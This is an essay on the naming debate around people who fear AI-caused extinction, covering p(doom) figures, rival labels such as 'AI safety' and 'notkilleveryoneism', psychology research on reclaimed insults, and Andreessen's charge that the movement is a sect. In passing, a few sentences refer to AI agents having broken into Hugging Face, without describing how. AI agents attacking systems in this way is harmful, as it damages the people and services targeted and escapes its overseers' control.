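A p(doom) of 10% has become conventional. Hinton told the BBC in September that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answer language models gave to the AI Impacts question. Since the models learned from text in which people keep quoting 10%, they are more likely to be repeating the figure than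 estimating the risk independently. Some of the people who agree on 10% may be repeating it too.

### Véliz's objection

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, thinks the estimates vary too widely to be credible. The Irish Times quotes two of her examples. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. The superforecasters who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 gave a 2.1% chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the population. She suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, but her main point is that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", and so we can learn little about the world from them.

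Some of the difference comes from the dates. If the risk is the same every year, 30.5% by 2200 works out at about 15% by 2100. But 15% is still seven times 2.1%, and the nine forecasters were estimating a worse outcome, the death of most people rather than a tenth of them. So the two groups can't both be about right.

Véliz can reasonably conclude that nobody has a method for estimating this risk that other competent people accept. Advocates who quote a p(doom) as though it were a measurement deserve her criticism, especially if they quote it to the nearest percentage point. But if we are clueless, we have no more reason to trust the low numbers than the high ones. Her view that the superforecasters are "probably closer" is itself a judgement about the size of the risk, which someone completely clueless couldn't make. Suppose we follow her and give the superforecasters' 2.1% nine times as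 much weight as the nine experts' 15%. The weighted average is a little over 3%, which is much lower than the numbers in headlines but very high for a catastrophe that would kill at least 800 million people.

The disagreement would matter less if people could check who forecasts well. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised the problem of falsifiability with Scripps News, as The Dossier had in June. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting nearer events. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI, then checks their accuracy. A bad record on next year's AI systems would be a reason to give someone's views on extinction less weight, though a good record wouldn't prove them right.

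Véliz also told The Irish Times that these forecasts make the world more dangerous, because frightened people become paralysed or hand power to anyone who promises safety. The Politico poll shows little sign of paralysis. A week after Hubinger's number made the news, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Her worry about power is harder to dismiss, since several of the people giving these estimates work for companies that say they can build AI safely. In interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

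## What other names have been tried, and why has none replaced "doomer"?

Researchers like Nanda and Phuong usually call their field "AI safety" or "AI alignment". Both names are older in this debate than "doomer" and sound more respectable, but they now cover so much other work that they no longer identify the people who fear extinction.

### "AI safety" and "AI alignment"

The blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, traces one attempt at a name. Around 2015, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" because it also covered ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, which made their own worry look more legitimate. This partly worked, but the broad name diluted the focus on extinction, so advocates later popularized "AI existential safety". By the time the director joined the institute,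 Yarin Gal, who shared the role, described his own work as "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety".

Landau-Taylor (2025) instead blames outsiders in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium magazine. He says people with smaller concerns, such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, took over "AI safety" to borrow the authority of the scientists who feared extinction. According to him, the original group didn't want a public fight, so it renamed itself "AI alignment", and then lost that name in the same way.

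Some readers rejected this history in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, where one annotated the claim about rebranding with "Seems wrong". The former research director's account suggests something more like gradual drift than a decision to rebrand. "Alignment" came into use at about the same time as "safety", and the author's 2021 PhD thesis noted that it had recently become the more popular term. If insiders did broaden "AI safety" on purpose, they have little basis for accusing newcomers of stealing it.

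Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2022, *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*) preferred "alignment" for a different reason. He thought "safety" suggested that people could succeed by building a harmless but useless AI, or by never taking risks, whereas he wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually. But he thought the meaning of "alignment" was already shifting and that he might need another word soon. One reader replied that the word was "already broken", because OpenAI had presented InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, as alignment work.

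*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the sequel to the research director's post, explains how that happened. "Alignment" originally meant making an AI whose goals match its users' closely enough that they can safely delegate to it. Most AI researchers thought this was a silly problem until GPT-3, the precursor of ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate words or answer questions, but it had learned only to continue a piece of text, so users had to prompt it with cleverly chosen examples. Alignment techniques trained it to follow instructions, which made it a product. Companies suddenly needed alignment, and the word came to mean getting language models to do what people ask.

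A researcher can now work on alignment for years without thinking about extinction. One told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and the author remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. The wider meaning can also mislead the public. When a company announces that its model is "aligned", the company means the model seems well behaved, but listeners may conclude that somebody has solved the problem Soares worried about.

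According to the first post, people have since gone back to using "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction, although it still covers other concerns. The Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have meanwhile associated "safety" with "wokeness", and some organizations, including the British institute, have switched to "AI security". *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends going back to "AI safety" and using "AI control" for the technical problem. It argues that humanity needs to stay in control whether or not AIs share its values.

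### Why respectable names get crowded

Suppose 100 people who fear extinction call themselves AI safety researchers. The name brings grants and jobs, so another 300 people who work on problems such as self-driving cars and biased chatbots adopt it. Their work does make AI safer, so they use the name honestly. But the chance that a given AI safety researcher fears extinction is now only one in four. If half of the original group switch to a new name in frustration, the chance falls to one in seven, and those who remain have more reason to leave.

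Because "doomer" is an insult, it doesn't attract newcomers in this way. Researchers who want grants for better lane-keeping software have no reason to call themselves doomers, so people who use the label for themselves nearly always fear some sort of catastrophe.

But this only deters people who want to adopt the label themselves. Critics can still stretch its meaning, and have applied it to senators who want a robot tax and residents who don't want a data centre next door. "Doomer" has therefore become vaguer too, though people still associate it with those who fear extinction because no other group has tried to claim it.

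"Doomer" is also familiar. Landau-Taylor says he regrets being rude but uses "AI Doomers" for lack of "any other clear, short name". A writer who switched to a politer name alone would have to explain it every time, and most of the benefit would come only after many others switched too. "Doomer" names a person, whereas "AI safety" and "AI alignment" name fields of work, and "doomers" fits in headlines where "people who work on AI safety" would be too long.

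### Names that newcomers wouldn't want

Yudkowsky tried the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" because, he complained, "AI safety" had come to mean "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics" associated with the academic left. One LessWrong user replied that people usually called those topics AI ethics. The new name was not an insult, but it was so blunt that, as with an insult, nobody working on anything else would want it.

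Some insiders used the name "AI notkilleveryoneism". Worley (2023) made it the title of a short blog post, *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, on 10 May 2023, and a commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay was still recommending "AI Notkilleveryoneism research" in 2025. But Landau-Taylor notes that the name never caught on among most of the people it was supposed to describe.

"Notkilleveryoneism" may have been held back more by being awkward to say than by being a joke. A commenter on *Anti-foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* pointed out that silly names often succeed. "Brexit" began as a play on "Grexit", and "YIMBY" ("yes in my back yard", for people who want more housing) is a silly name based on another silly name, yet YIMBYs have got laws passed. But both of those words have two syllables, while "notkilleveryoneism" has at least seven, and "notkilleveryoneist" is an uncomfortable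 word for a person. One LessWrong user wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum along these lines but couldn't think of a version that was reasonable to say aloud.

The name isn't fully accurate either, because it leaves out the fear that people will survive but permanently lose control. Worley wrote that it still felt weird to discuss stakes "higher than merely killing all humans".

"AI existential safety" covers both outcomes, and scholars have adopted it. For example, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, has the phrase in its subtitle. In conversation, people tend to shorten it back to "AI safety".

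### Pessimists, preppers and realists

The advocate who polled party guests about "doomer" suggested "AI pessimist" for people who think a bad outcome is quite likely and "AI concerned" for those who think it is likely enough to worry about. Another LessWrong user objected that many people are pessimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticize the AI industry and the doomers equally harshly. Defector's September 2026 column *What If We Could Have A Future?* says there are "plenty of good reasons to unplug Claude" but dismisses the idea that AI will exterminate humanity as laughable. Its author is an AI pessimist by any ordinary standard, but not a doomer.

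"Pessimist" can also describe a forecast or a temperament. A commenter on *What's in a name* said he could call himself an AI optimist because he thought a treaty against superintelligence was quite achievable. He added that some people who expect AI to wipe out humanity are optimists too, because they would welcome it.

The discussion after the party poll produced one compromise, "MIRI-style pessimist". A user who had been saying "doomer" suggested it, and another welcomed it as much more precise and free of built-in insult. The name works well for readers who know what MIRI is, but others would need it explained.

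Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed naming people according to their p(doom). Those below 2% would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those at 2–20% "AGI-wary", those at 20–80% "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% "AGI-grim". He suggested separate terms for views about whether and when to build AGI, which is sensible, since two people can agree about the danger and disagree about what to do. But his bands share a problem with p(doom), which is that a person's number can depend on how much weight they give to other people's opinions. Hinton is "AGI-alarmed" by his own reading of the arguments, but "AGI-wary" once he takes account of people who disagree with him.

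Nevin Freeman's search for an alternative to "doomer" produced "AI prepper". The name is short and vivid, but preppers prepare for a disaster they don't expect to stop, so it suggests the fatalism that most AI risk advocates reject. People sometimes use "safetyist" for anyone worried about existential risk, but "safety" was already too broad a word, and adding "-ist" makes it sound like a doctrine. "Realist" would be worse, because everyone in the debate, including the accelerationists, thinks they are being realistic.

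### Names based on a demand

A campaign can avoid these arguments by naming itself after what it wants. The activist group Pause AI has a short, clear name that accelerationists would not adopt. Landau-Taylor calls the name a euphemism because some of the people behind the slogan want to halt research altogether, and "Stop AI" would be more candid for them.

But "pause" is too narrow a name for everyone who fears extinction. One of Landau-Taylor's readers said that most AI policy organizations, with the possible exception of MIRI, are not working towards a pause. They want things like more transparency, more safety research and the groundwork for international agreements. Amodei takes the risk of extinction seriously but opposes a pause.

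It is also too broad. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, relayed a report of a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. He also quoted the pollster David Shor, who found that 80% of voters thought widespread job losses were likely within five to ten years, and 64% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many people who joined a movement for a pause would therefore be worried mostly about their jobs. Campaigners should welcome them, but the name would then no longer distinguish people who fear extinction.

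"Pro-human" would appeal to an even wider range of people. It could cover a screenwriter who wants to keep her job, a priest who dislikes chatbot companions and a researcher who expects extinction. That makes it a good name for a coalition, but opponents will resent the implication that they are anti-human.

### The apocaloptimists

"Apocaloptimist" comes from *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026. Focus Features' *The AI Doc* (2026), the distributor's page, gives a release date of 27 March and describes the film as a father-to-be's attempt to "figure out what is happening with all this AI insanity". De Facto Film Reviews' *The AI Doc* credits the film with coining "apocaloptimism", a blend of "apocalypse" and "optimism" that describes how Roher balances his anxiety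 with hope.

"Apocaloptimist" avoids the suggestion of fatalism better than any other candidate, since it means someone who thinks disaster is possible and hopes to avoid it. Shapira, who puts the risk at 50% and campaigns for a pause, would qualify, but so would nearly everyone else who has thought about the subject. The cast list in Campus Theatre's *The AI Doc* (2026) includes Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Bender, and at least the first three could call themselves apocaloptimists without changing any of their views. Reviewers still needed the old names, and The Verge's headline for Pulliam-Moore's (2026) review, *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, used "doomers" for one of the camps the film was supposed to please.

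The table compares the main candidates with "doomer".

| Name | Do AI risk advocates use it of themselves? | Does it make the belief clear? | Does it fit in a headline? | Could others take it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Yes, widely | No | Yes | Yes, and they did |
| AI alignment | Yes, mostly researchers | No | Yes | Yes, and they did |
| AI existential safety | Yes, mostly scholars | Fairly well | Barely | Unlikely |
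| AI notkilleveryoneism | A few, half-jokingly | Yes, for extinction | No | Very unlikely |
| AI pessimist | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes, by other critics of AI |
| AI prepper | Rarely | Partly, but it suggests fatalism | Yes | Possibly |
| Pause AI | Yes, people who want a pause | No, only the demand | Yes | Yes, by people worried about jobs |
| Apocaloptimist | Rarely | Partly | Just about | Yes, by almost anyone |
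| Doomer | Some do | Roughly | Yes | Unlikely, but critics stretch it |

The names that describe the belief most clearly are clumsy, and most of the short ones also fit people with other worries. "Doomer" is short and fairly clear, but impolite. Critics do much of the naming, and they have little reason to mind the impoliteness.

### "AI risk denier"

Some advocates have looked for a name for the other side instead. In one online discussion, they wanted something as short and catchy as "doomer", with "exactly the same level of implied respect". The suggestions included "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "AI maniacs". Tyler Cowen had used "Doers" in an email, a kinder label than "doomer". Someone also proposed "deniers", after climate change deniers.

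A LessWrong user recalled a large meme about "AI Risk Deniers" that had angered Alexandros Marinos, a critic of the doomers. The user thought that either the account AI Safety Memes or the campaigner Connor Leahy had posted it, but couldn't find it again. The user also predicted that critics would answer a request to stop saying "doomer" with "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers."

In September 2026 the phrase reached a national magazine with The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The article criticizes progressives who dismissed the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as marketing. It reasonably asks how Coxon could be advertising a company he attacked as he left. It also cites a Pew poll in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Any marketing has therefore failed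 with the public, but those progressives think it is aimed at investors.

The headline uses "deniers", but the article mostly uses "AI skeptics", which is milder and more accurate for most of them. Gebru comes closest to fitting "denier". Asked to debunk one account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she hadn't spent decades on research to talk about "the Cookie Monster not being real". Newport, whom the article also mentions, mainly doubts that the companies are sincere. The word would be plainly wrong for Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. It rejects talk of p(doom) and sees little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but it also says that software can do "terrible damage" without being autonomous, and that governments should prepare for it.

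The headline is also a little awkward for The Nation, which Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* had listed earlier in 2026 among the left-wing publications that played down AI's abilities. The article quoted a passage comparing what AI knows with what a calculator knows about 2 plus 3. A magazine's contributors can disagree, and people can change their minds, but the September headline hardly allows for an honest mistake.

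In the discussion about names, defenders of "denier" argued that it was no harsher than "doomer". One of them thought the comparison with climate change was fair because the claim at issue was only that AGI poses a risk of extinction, and he found it irrational to reject such a modest claim. His opponent accepted that claim but said that climate scientists had trillions of measurements, while people worried about AI had perhaps a hundred relevant pieces of evidence. There is more evidence now, but the opponent's point still holds for stronger claims. A person can accept that AI agents broke into Hugging Face and still reasonably think extinction is very unlikely. "Denier" is also likely to spread from people who put the risk at zero to people who put it at 1%, much as "doomer" spread from people who put it at 80% to people who put it at 5%.

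An advocate's reason for rejecting "doomer" determines whether they can consistently use "denier". Those who think labels turn beliefs into identities, or that nobody should impose a mocking name on other people, have the same reasons to avoid "denier". Someone who, like Amodei, objects only that "doomer" doesn't describe him accurately could consistently call a person who says there is no risk at all a "denier". The Nation is also consistent, because it uses both words.

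The commenter on *What's in a name* had seen "AI risk sceptic" in a paper and liked it. That term would serve most purposes better, because it names what the person doubts and doesn't imply bad faith. It may not please everyone, though. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports Bender's complaint that the news media either ignore critical voices or relegate them to the "sceptics box", but she seems to object less to the word than to how little attention those voices receive.

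## What does research on reclaimed insults predict?

Since no other name has replaced "doomer", advocates can keep rejecting it or try to reclaim it. Psychologists have studied reclaimed insults for more than twenty years, mostly slurs for gay people, women and ethnic minorities. None of their experiments used the word "doomer", so their findings apply to it only by analogy. They suggest that calling oneself a doomer may make the word seem less insulting to people who understand the reason for doing so. It will probably have little effect on anyone else, and it may lose the speaker some goodwill.

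### Power over a word

The social psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues set out the leading theory in a book chapter, *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky, Hugenberg et al., 2003), and tested it with ten experiments in a journal paper of the same title (Galinsky, Wang et al., 2013). An insult usually belongs to the people who use it against others, and in this theory, targets who call themselves by it challenge that ownership. They feel more powerful, onlookers see them and their group as more powerful, and the word begins to seem less negative. Power also encourages self-labelling, because people who think their group is strong are readier to adopt the insult. A group that already has some power can therefore gain more by adopting the insult, while a weak group may never adopt it.

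Participants in the first experiment listed insults for a group they belonged to, then recalled a time when the group either had power or lacked it. Those who recalled the group having power were more willing to apply the insults to themselves. In the second experiment, recalling the group's power had this effect, but recalling their own power did not.

Other experiments tested what onlookers infer. Readers of a short story about two schoolboys thought Bill had more power if he said "I'm queer" than if Tom called him queer. Readers of a news report thought Crimeans had more power as a group if a Crimean at a public meeting applied an insult to himself than if the audience applied it to him. The researchers had invented the insult, so readers had no existing feelings about it. The last two experiments compared insults with ordinary words. Self-labelling took some of the stigma out of "bitch"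 but made no difference to "woman".

Two of the ten experiments asked people to remember either calling themselves by an insult or hearing it from somebody else. Those who remembered labelling themselves recalled feeling more powerful, and in the later experiment they also judged the word less negative. Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2024), in *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, report an average sample of 73.5 people for these two experiments and effects of 0.52 to 0.65 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the self-labelling group would give a more favourable answer than a random person from the other group about two times in three. But an experiment with 74 people split into two equal groups would detect a real effect of half a standard deviation only a little more than half the time.

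Bianchi and colleagues repeated the exercise with gay men and homophobic insults, and added a third kind of memory, in which another gay man had used the word. In their first study, 158 men each recalled one occasion. In the second, 99 men each recalled all three kinds. The men rated the word's negativity and their own sense of power from 1 to 7.

| Who used the word | Negativity, first study | Negativity, second study | Power, first study | Power, second study |
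|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, of himself | 4.33 | 3.58 | 5.19 | 5.55 |
| Another gay man | 3.93 | 4.04 | 4.24 | 4.25 |
| A heterosexual man | 6.25 | 6.30 | 2.92 | 2.46 |

The gap in negativity between self-labelling and an outsider's insult was 1.19 standard deviations in the first study and 1.83 in the second, roughly two to three times the original effects. Words from another gay man seemed about as mild to participants as words they had used for themselves, but they felt more powerful when they had chosen the word.

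These results are weaker than they look, because the memories differed in more than who said the word. In the first study, 85% of the occasions with a heterosexual man were plainly attacks. Of the self-labelling occasions, 11% were plainly attacks and 36% were jokes. A man who remembers joking with friends will rate a word more kindly than one who remembers abuse in the street, whoever said it. The second study also excluded 235 of its 340 volunteers, mostly because they could not supply all three memories, so it included only men who had already called themselves by a slur. Both studies measured how the targets felt, whereas AI risk advocates who adopt "doomer" mostly want to change what other people think.

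### What onlookers think

The Slants are an American rock band whose Asian American members chose a slur as their name to reclaim it. The US government refused to register the name as a trademark because it disparaged Asians, and the Supreme Court sided with the band in 2017. Shortly before that ruling, Gibson, Epstein and Magarian (2020), in *Taming Uncivil Discourse*, asked about 2,050 non-Asian Americans and 510 Americans of East Asian ancestry what they thought of the name. Half of the respondents saw a photograph of the real band, and the other half saw a fictitious band with European features.

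People who saw the real band were much more likely to think it wanted to reclaim the word. Among them, those who thought so tended to find the name less disparaging, with a correlation of −0.47 for East Asian respondents and −0.24 for the rest. Gibson and colleagues concluded that reappropriation can disarm an insult, mainly when onlookers can work out why the speaker is using it.

However, they assigned only the photograph at random, and its overall effect went slightly the other way. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is most disparaging, the name averaged 0.51 with the European-looking band. With the real band, it averaged about 0.55 among East Asian respondents and 0.59 among the others, judging by the correlations they report. Perhaps the real band reminded people whom the word insults. The correlation with motives may also partly reflect temperament, since someone relaxed about the name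 could also be inclined to credit the band with good intentions. Gibson and colleagues ran an extra survey that supported their view that people judge the motive first, but they still didn't assign those judgements at random. Among non-Asians who most favoured inequality between groups, those who saw a good motive even tended to find the name more disparaging.

Klysing, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels for Lesbian Women and Gay Men*, reported results less encouraging for self-labellers. Their 276 participants read about a woman or man who used a plain label ("lesbian" or "gay"), a reclaimed one ("queer") or a harsher slur. Using the harsher slur did not make speakers seem more powerful, and it made gay men seem to have less agency. Participants found the plain labels least offensive.

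This doesn't directly contradict Galinsky, who compared different speakers using the same word. Klysing and colleagues kept the speaker the same and changed the word, which is closer to the choice an advocate faces at a public meeting. She can introduce herself as a doomer or as someone who works on AI risk, but she can't control whether a critic later calls her a doomer.

Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) describes seven studies by Gloria Cheng, Jennifer Whitson and Cynthia Wang that compared people who said "I am X" with people who said "I am not X". Liron Shapira and Dario Amodei differ in almost exactly this way. Onlookers judged the slur less negative when speakers claimed it than when they rejected it, but they also judged the speakers who claimed it less likable and less deserving of a job or promotion.

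In one study, participants thought they were chatting with another participant called Minji, who mentioned her blog, whose title either claimed or rejected an anti-Asian slur. Those who saw her claim it were significantly less likely to want her as the leader in a later task. The backlash came mainly from people who believed existing social hierarchies were fair, and the researchers think such people felt threatened.

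If these results carry over, Shapira is helping the movement slightly while hurting himself, and Amodei's denial protects Amodei. Wang, Whitson and colleagues (2017) had already warned in *Challenge Your Stigma* that escaping a stigma can help the individual but leave the stigma unchanged or even reinforce it. The seven studies didn't test refusing the label while applying it to other people, as Amodei does.

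It is less clear that the backlash would carry over. Minji seemed to challenge an ethnic hierarchy, while a doomer mostly challenges AI companies and their supporters. An official with no stake in those companies may not feel threatened, and may dislike the label only because it sounds odd.

### How the meaning changes

Philosophers of language have tried to explain how one speaker can use a word as an insult while another uses it to express solidarity. In a 2014 paper, Claudia Bianchi (not the psychologist mentioned above) treated the friendly use as an echo, similar to irony. A gay man who calls a friend "queer" repeats the bigot's word in a way that makes it obvious he rejects what the bigot means by it. On this account, the word doesn't have to acquire a second meaning, but the listener has to notice the echo.

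In *Reclamation*, Popa-Wyatt describes a slur as a move in a conversation that gives the speaker a dominant role and the target a subordinate one. The move works only if those roles are plausible. When members of the target group call themselves by the word, they don't fit the role of oppressor, so the insult fails. If they do this together and often enough, the word can start to give members a role with power. Popa-Wyatt thinks a lone member usually lacks the power to change the word in this way. Meanwhile, bigots can keep using it in the old way.

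She uses a simple game to explain why members would bother. The numbers below are the changes in the target's power.

| | A critic uses the insult | No critic uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The target proudly adopts the word | 0 or +1 | +1 |
| The target says nothing | −1 | 0 |

Popa-Wyatt concludes that adopting the word is always the best choice, because it leaves the target at least one point better off in either column. But the game treats the group as a single player and leaves out the personal penalty that Cheng, Whitson and Wang found. Suppose a speaker who adopts the word loses 1.5 points of goodwill. If an insult and a proud reply cancel out, she does better to keep quiet in both columns, even though her silence leaves the group worse off. That may be partly why a man with his own show calls himself a doomer more readily than a civil servant does.

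### Queer, suffragette and Luddite

"Queer" is the best-known successfully reclaimed insult. Gay men used it among themselves early in the twentieth century, but by the time of the Stonewall riots in New York in 1969 the community usually called itself "gay". Popa-Wyatt dates the serious public attempt to reclaim "queer" to the 1980s and 1990s, after gay people had won some acceptance. At New York's Pride in 1990, activists handed out a flyer that called the word "a sly and ironic weapon" to steal from homophobes, and the new group Queer Nation chanted, "We're here, we're queer, get used to it." This order fits Galinsky's claim that power encourages self-labelling. Some gay people still reject the word, and Klysing and colleagues' participants found it more offensive than "gay" or "lesbian" more than thirty years after the flyer.

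"Suffragette" is a better match for "doomer" because it named a group with a shared demand. The Daily Mail coined it in 1906 to mock the Women's Social and Political Union, Emmeline Pankhurst's militant campaign for women's votes. The militants adopted it and in 1912 launched a newspaper called *The Suffragette*. The larger and law-abiding National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies kept the older name, "suffragist". Some British women got the vote in 1918, and women got it on equal terms with men in 1928. People now generally say "suffragette" with respect, and often use it for both kinds of campaigner.

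The opposite happened to the Luddites, whose own name for themselves became an insult. They were English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811 and named themselves after Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. The government sent soldiers against them, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the movement was over within a few years. "Luddite" later became an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology, although many Luddites had objected mainly to employers using machines to cut wages. Some recent writers have tried to make the word respectable again, with little effect on its everyday meaning.

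People may respect the word "suffragette" because women got the vote, regardless of the militants' decision to accept a hostile name. The Luddites chose a friendly name, but their cause lost. A few famous words can't establish whether winning made the difference. They also make successful adoption of an insult look more common than it is, because most people have never heard of the insults that groups tried to adopt and gave up.

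### "Doomer", condition by condition

In the experiments, self-labelling helped only when the word was already an insult. "Doomer" is an insult when David Sacks uses it to dismiss people, but hardly one when a journalist uses it as a convenient name for one camp. This condition weakly supports adopting the label, since "doomer" carries some stigma to remove, although less than any of the slurs in the experiments.

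Group power more clearly favours adopting the label. People who worry about extinction include Nobel laureates and heads of companies, and they have wealthy donors and access to governments. Galinsky's theory implies that members who notice this power should be more willing to adopt the insult, and that onlookers should more easily see them as in control of it.

The high status of some members can also make the word harder to reclaim. Popa-Wyatt points out that people haven't tried to reclaim insults for powerful groups, such as "limey" for the British, because reclaiming a word is a way to resist oppression. Onlookers who see a movement with rich backers may not think anyone in it needs defending. She allows that a group can reclaim a word if it merely feels oppressed or insulted, as Donald Trump's supporters did with "deplorables". But most high-status doomers don't call themselves doomers,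 so they make the group look stronger without improving the word's reputation.

Disagreement among members suggests that reclaiming "doomer" may not succeed. Popa-Wyatt summarizes the 2003 chapter as describing three levels of reappropriation. Individuals use the word first, then the group adopts it as a symbol to rally around, and finally outsiders accept its new value. "Doomer" seems to be at the first level. Shapira and Borretti use it, but MIRI, Pause AI and ControlAI all campaign under other names. The suffragists show that a whole movement doesn't have to agree. But the suffragettes had an organization and a newspaper behind their name, and the closest equivalent for "doomer" is Shapira's show.

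Members of a group can also use a word against one another. Popa-Wyatt notes that less conspicuous gay men used words like "fairy" for flamboyant ones, sometimes with contempt. Amodei's remarks about doomers are somewhat similar. Bianchi and colleagues found that insults from fellow members seemed mild on average, but about a quarter of the time they were still plainly attacks.

Onlookers also need to recognize who is speaking and why. Gibson and colleagues' respondents could see from a photograph that The Slants were Asian, but a fear of extinction by AI isn't visible in a photograph. Viewers of Shapira's Doom Debates have the fire and the singing robots as clues, but people who see the word almost anywhere else, such as in a headline, usually lack such clues.

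A more serious difficulty is that doomers are defined by an opinion. Pride is a reasonable answer to contempt for gay people, which is unjust whatever they believe, but it does not answer a critic who says a doomer's belief about AI is false, as it may be. According to Popa-Wyatt, the benefits of self-labelling do not extend to words such as "Nazi", where people think the contempt is justified. Doomers are nothing like Nazis, but critics who think doomers are spreading a harmful delusion will also think contempt for them is justified.

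Still, political groups have reclaimed insults. "Whig" and "Tory" both began as insults in seventeenth-century Britain, and many Conservatives now call themselves Tories. So this condition counts against reappropriation among people who find the fear of AI ridiculous, and is closer to neutral among people who think the fear might be justified.

Whitson, Anicich and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating stigma and group conflict*, linked self-labelling with stronger identification with one's group. This is usually a benefit and may help an ethnic minority stick together, but it is less useful to an opinion group. Among doomers, it would add to the worry that the label makes it harder for people to change their minds.

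The literal meaning of "doomer" is probably the biggest obstacle to reclaiming it. The "-ette" in "suffragette" was mocking, but the rest of the word referred to the vote the campaigners wanted, so they could accept it without conceding anything. "Queer" originally meant "odd", and activists could reply that there was nothing wrong with being odd. Popa-Wyatt cites the philosopher Robin Jeshion, who calls this step "polarity reversal", because the word goes from expressing something bad to expressing something good. Nobody can present doom as something good, least of all people trying to prevent it.

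Claudia Bianchi's idea of an echo has the same problem. A gay man who echoes a slur rejects everything the bigot meant by it. When Shapira calls himself a doomer, he rejects the contempt but keeps much of the forecast. Listeners have to work out which part he is rejecting, and if they get it wrong, they will think he is confirming his critics' claim that he thinks everyone is doomed.

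## Does calling oneself a doomer make the movement look like an apocalyptic sect?

Calling oneself a "doomer" makes it a little easier to compare the movement to an apocalyptic sect, since some listeners may take the word literally. But the label is not the main source of the comparison. Critics made it before many advocates had adopted the word, and they mostly pointed to the belief in extinction and the drastic measures that some believers proposed.

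### Andreessen's charge

The best-known version of the charge that the movement resembles an apocalyptic sect is in Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen*).

Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believe in the danger, while "Bootleggers" expect to profit from the rules. He offers three explanations for the Baptists: some build AI themselves and exaggerate its danger to make their work sound important, others are "paid to be doomers", and the rest have joined a cult.

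He argues that "AI risk" has become another of California's thousands of cults, many of them harmless and a few murderous. He says it has attracted real experts and rich donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. In his view, its members sound extreme because they have whipped themselves into a frenzy, not because they know something others don't, so their beliefs should not decide the law.

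The comparison to a sect has a serious point, because agreement among a hundred friends who talked one another into a belief is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached it separately. The point applies best to the rationalists of the San Francisco Bay Area, and one of Andreessen's links goes to a LessWrong post about its writer's experiences at and around MIRI. It applies less well to Hinton and Bengio, who made their careers elsewhere and had signed the statement on extinction a week before Andreessen's essay appeared.

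Andreessen also argues that the movement matches Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, which he quotes with his own additions in brackets. Millenarians believe that a great transformation of society is coming and that only dramatic events can change the world. They expect a devout group to bring the change about or survive it, and a purified world to follow in which the believers are rewarded.

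Part of Andreessen's description fits people who think that only a worldwide ban can prevent extinction, because they do want dramatic measures. He could cite an essay in Time in which Yudkowsky called on governments to enforce such a ban, if necessary by bombing a rogue data centre. Andreessen describes this as "calling for physical violence", which is accurate but makes the enforcement of a treaty sound like terrorism.

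The ending of Andreessen's comparison with an apocalyptic sect fits badly. His only equivalent of the purified world is "AI bans", and the believers' reward is that people acknowledge they were right. An engineer who warned that a bridge was unsafe would hope for much the same. Soares and others hope that humanity will one day build superintelligence safely and have a wonderful future, which would have been a better match.

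But Andreessen has a similar hope. He thinks AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created, calls its development "a moral obligation", and says that if it replaced all human labour, the economy would spiral up to "a material utopia". These beliefs don't make him a cultist, so expecting AI to transform the world is poor evidence that someone has joined a cult.

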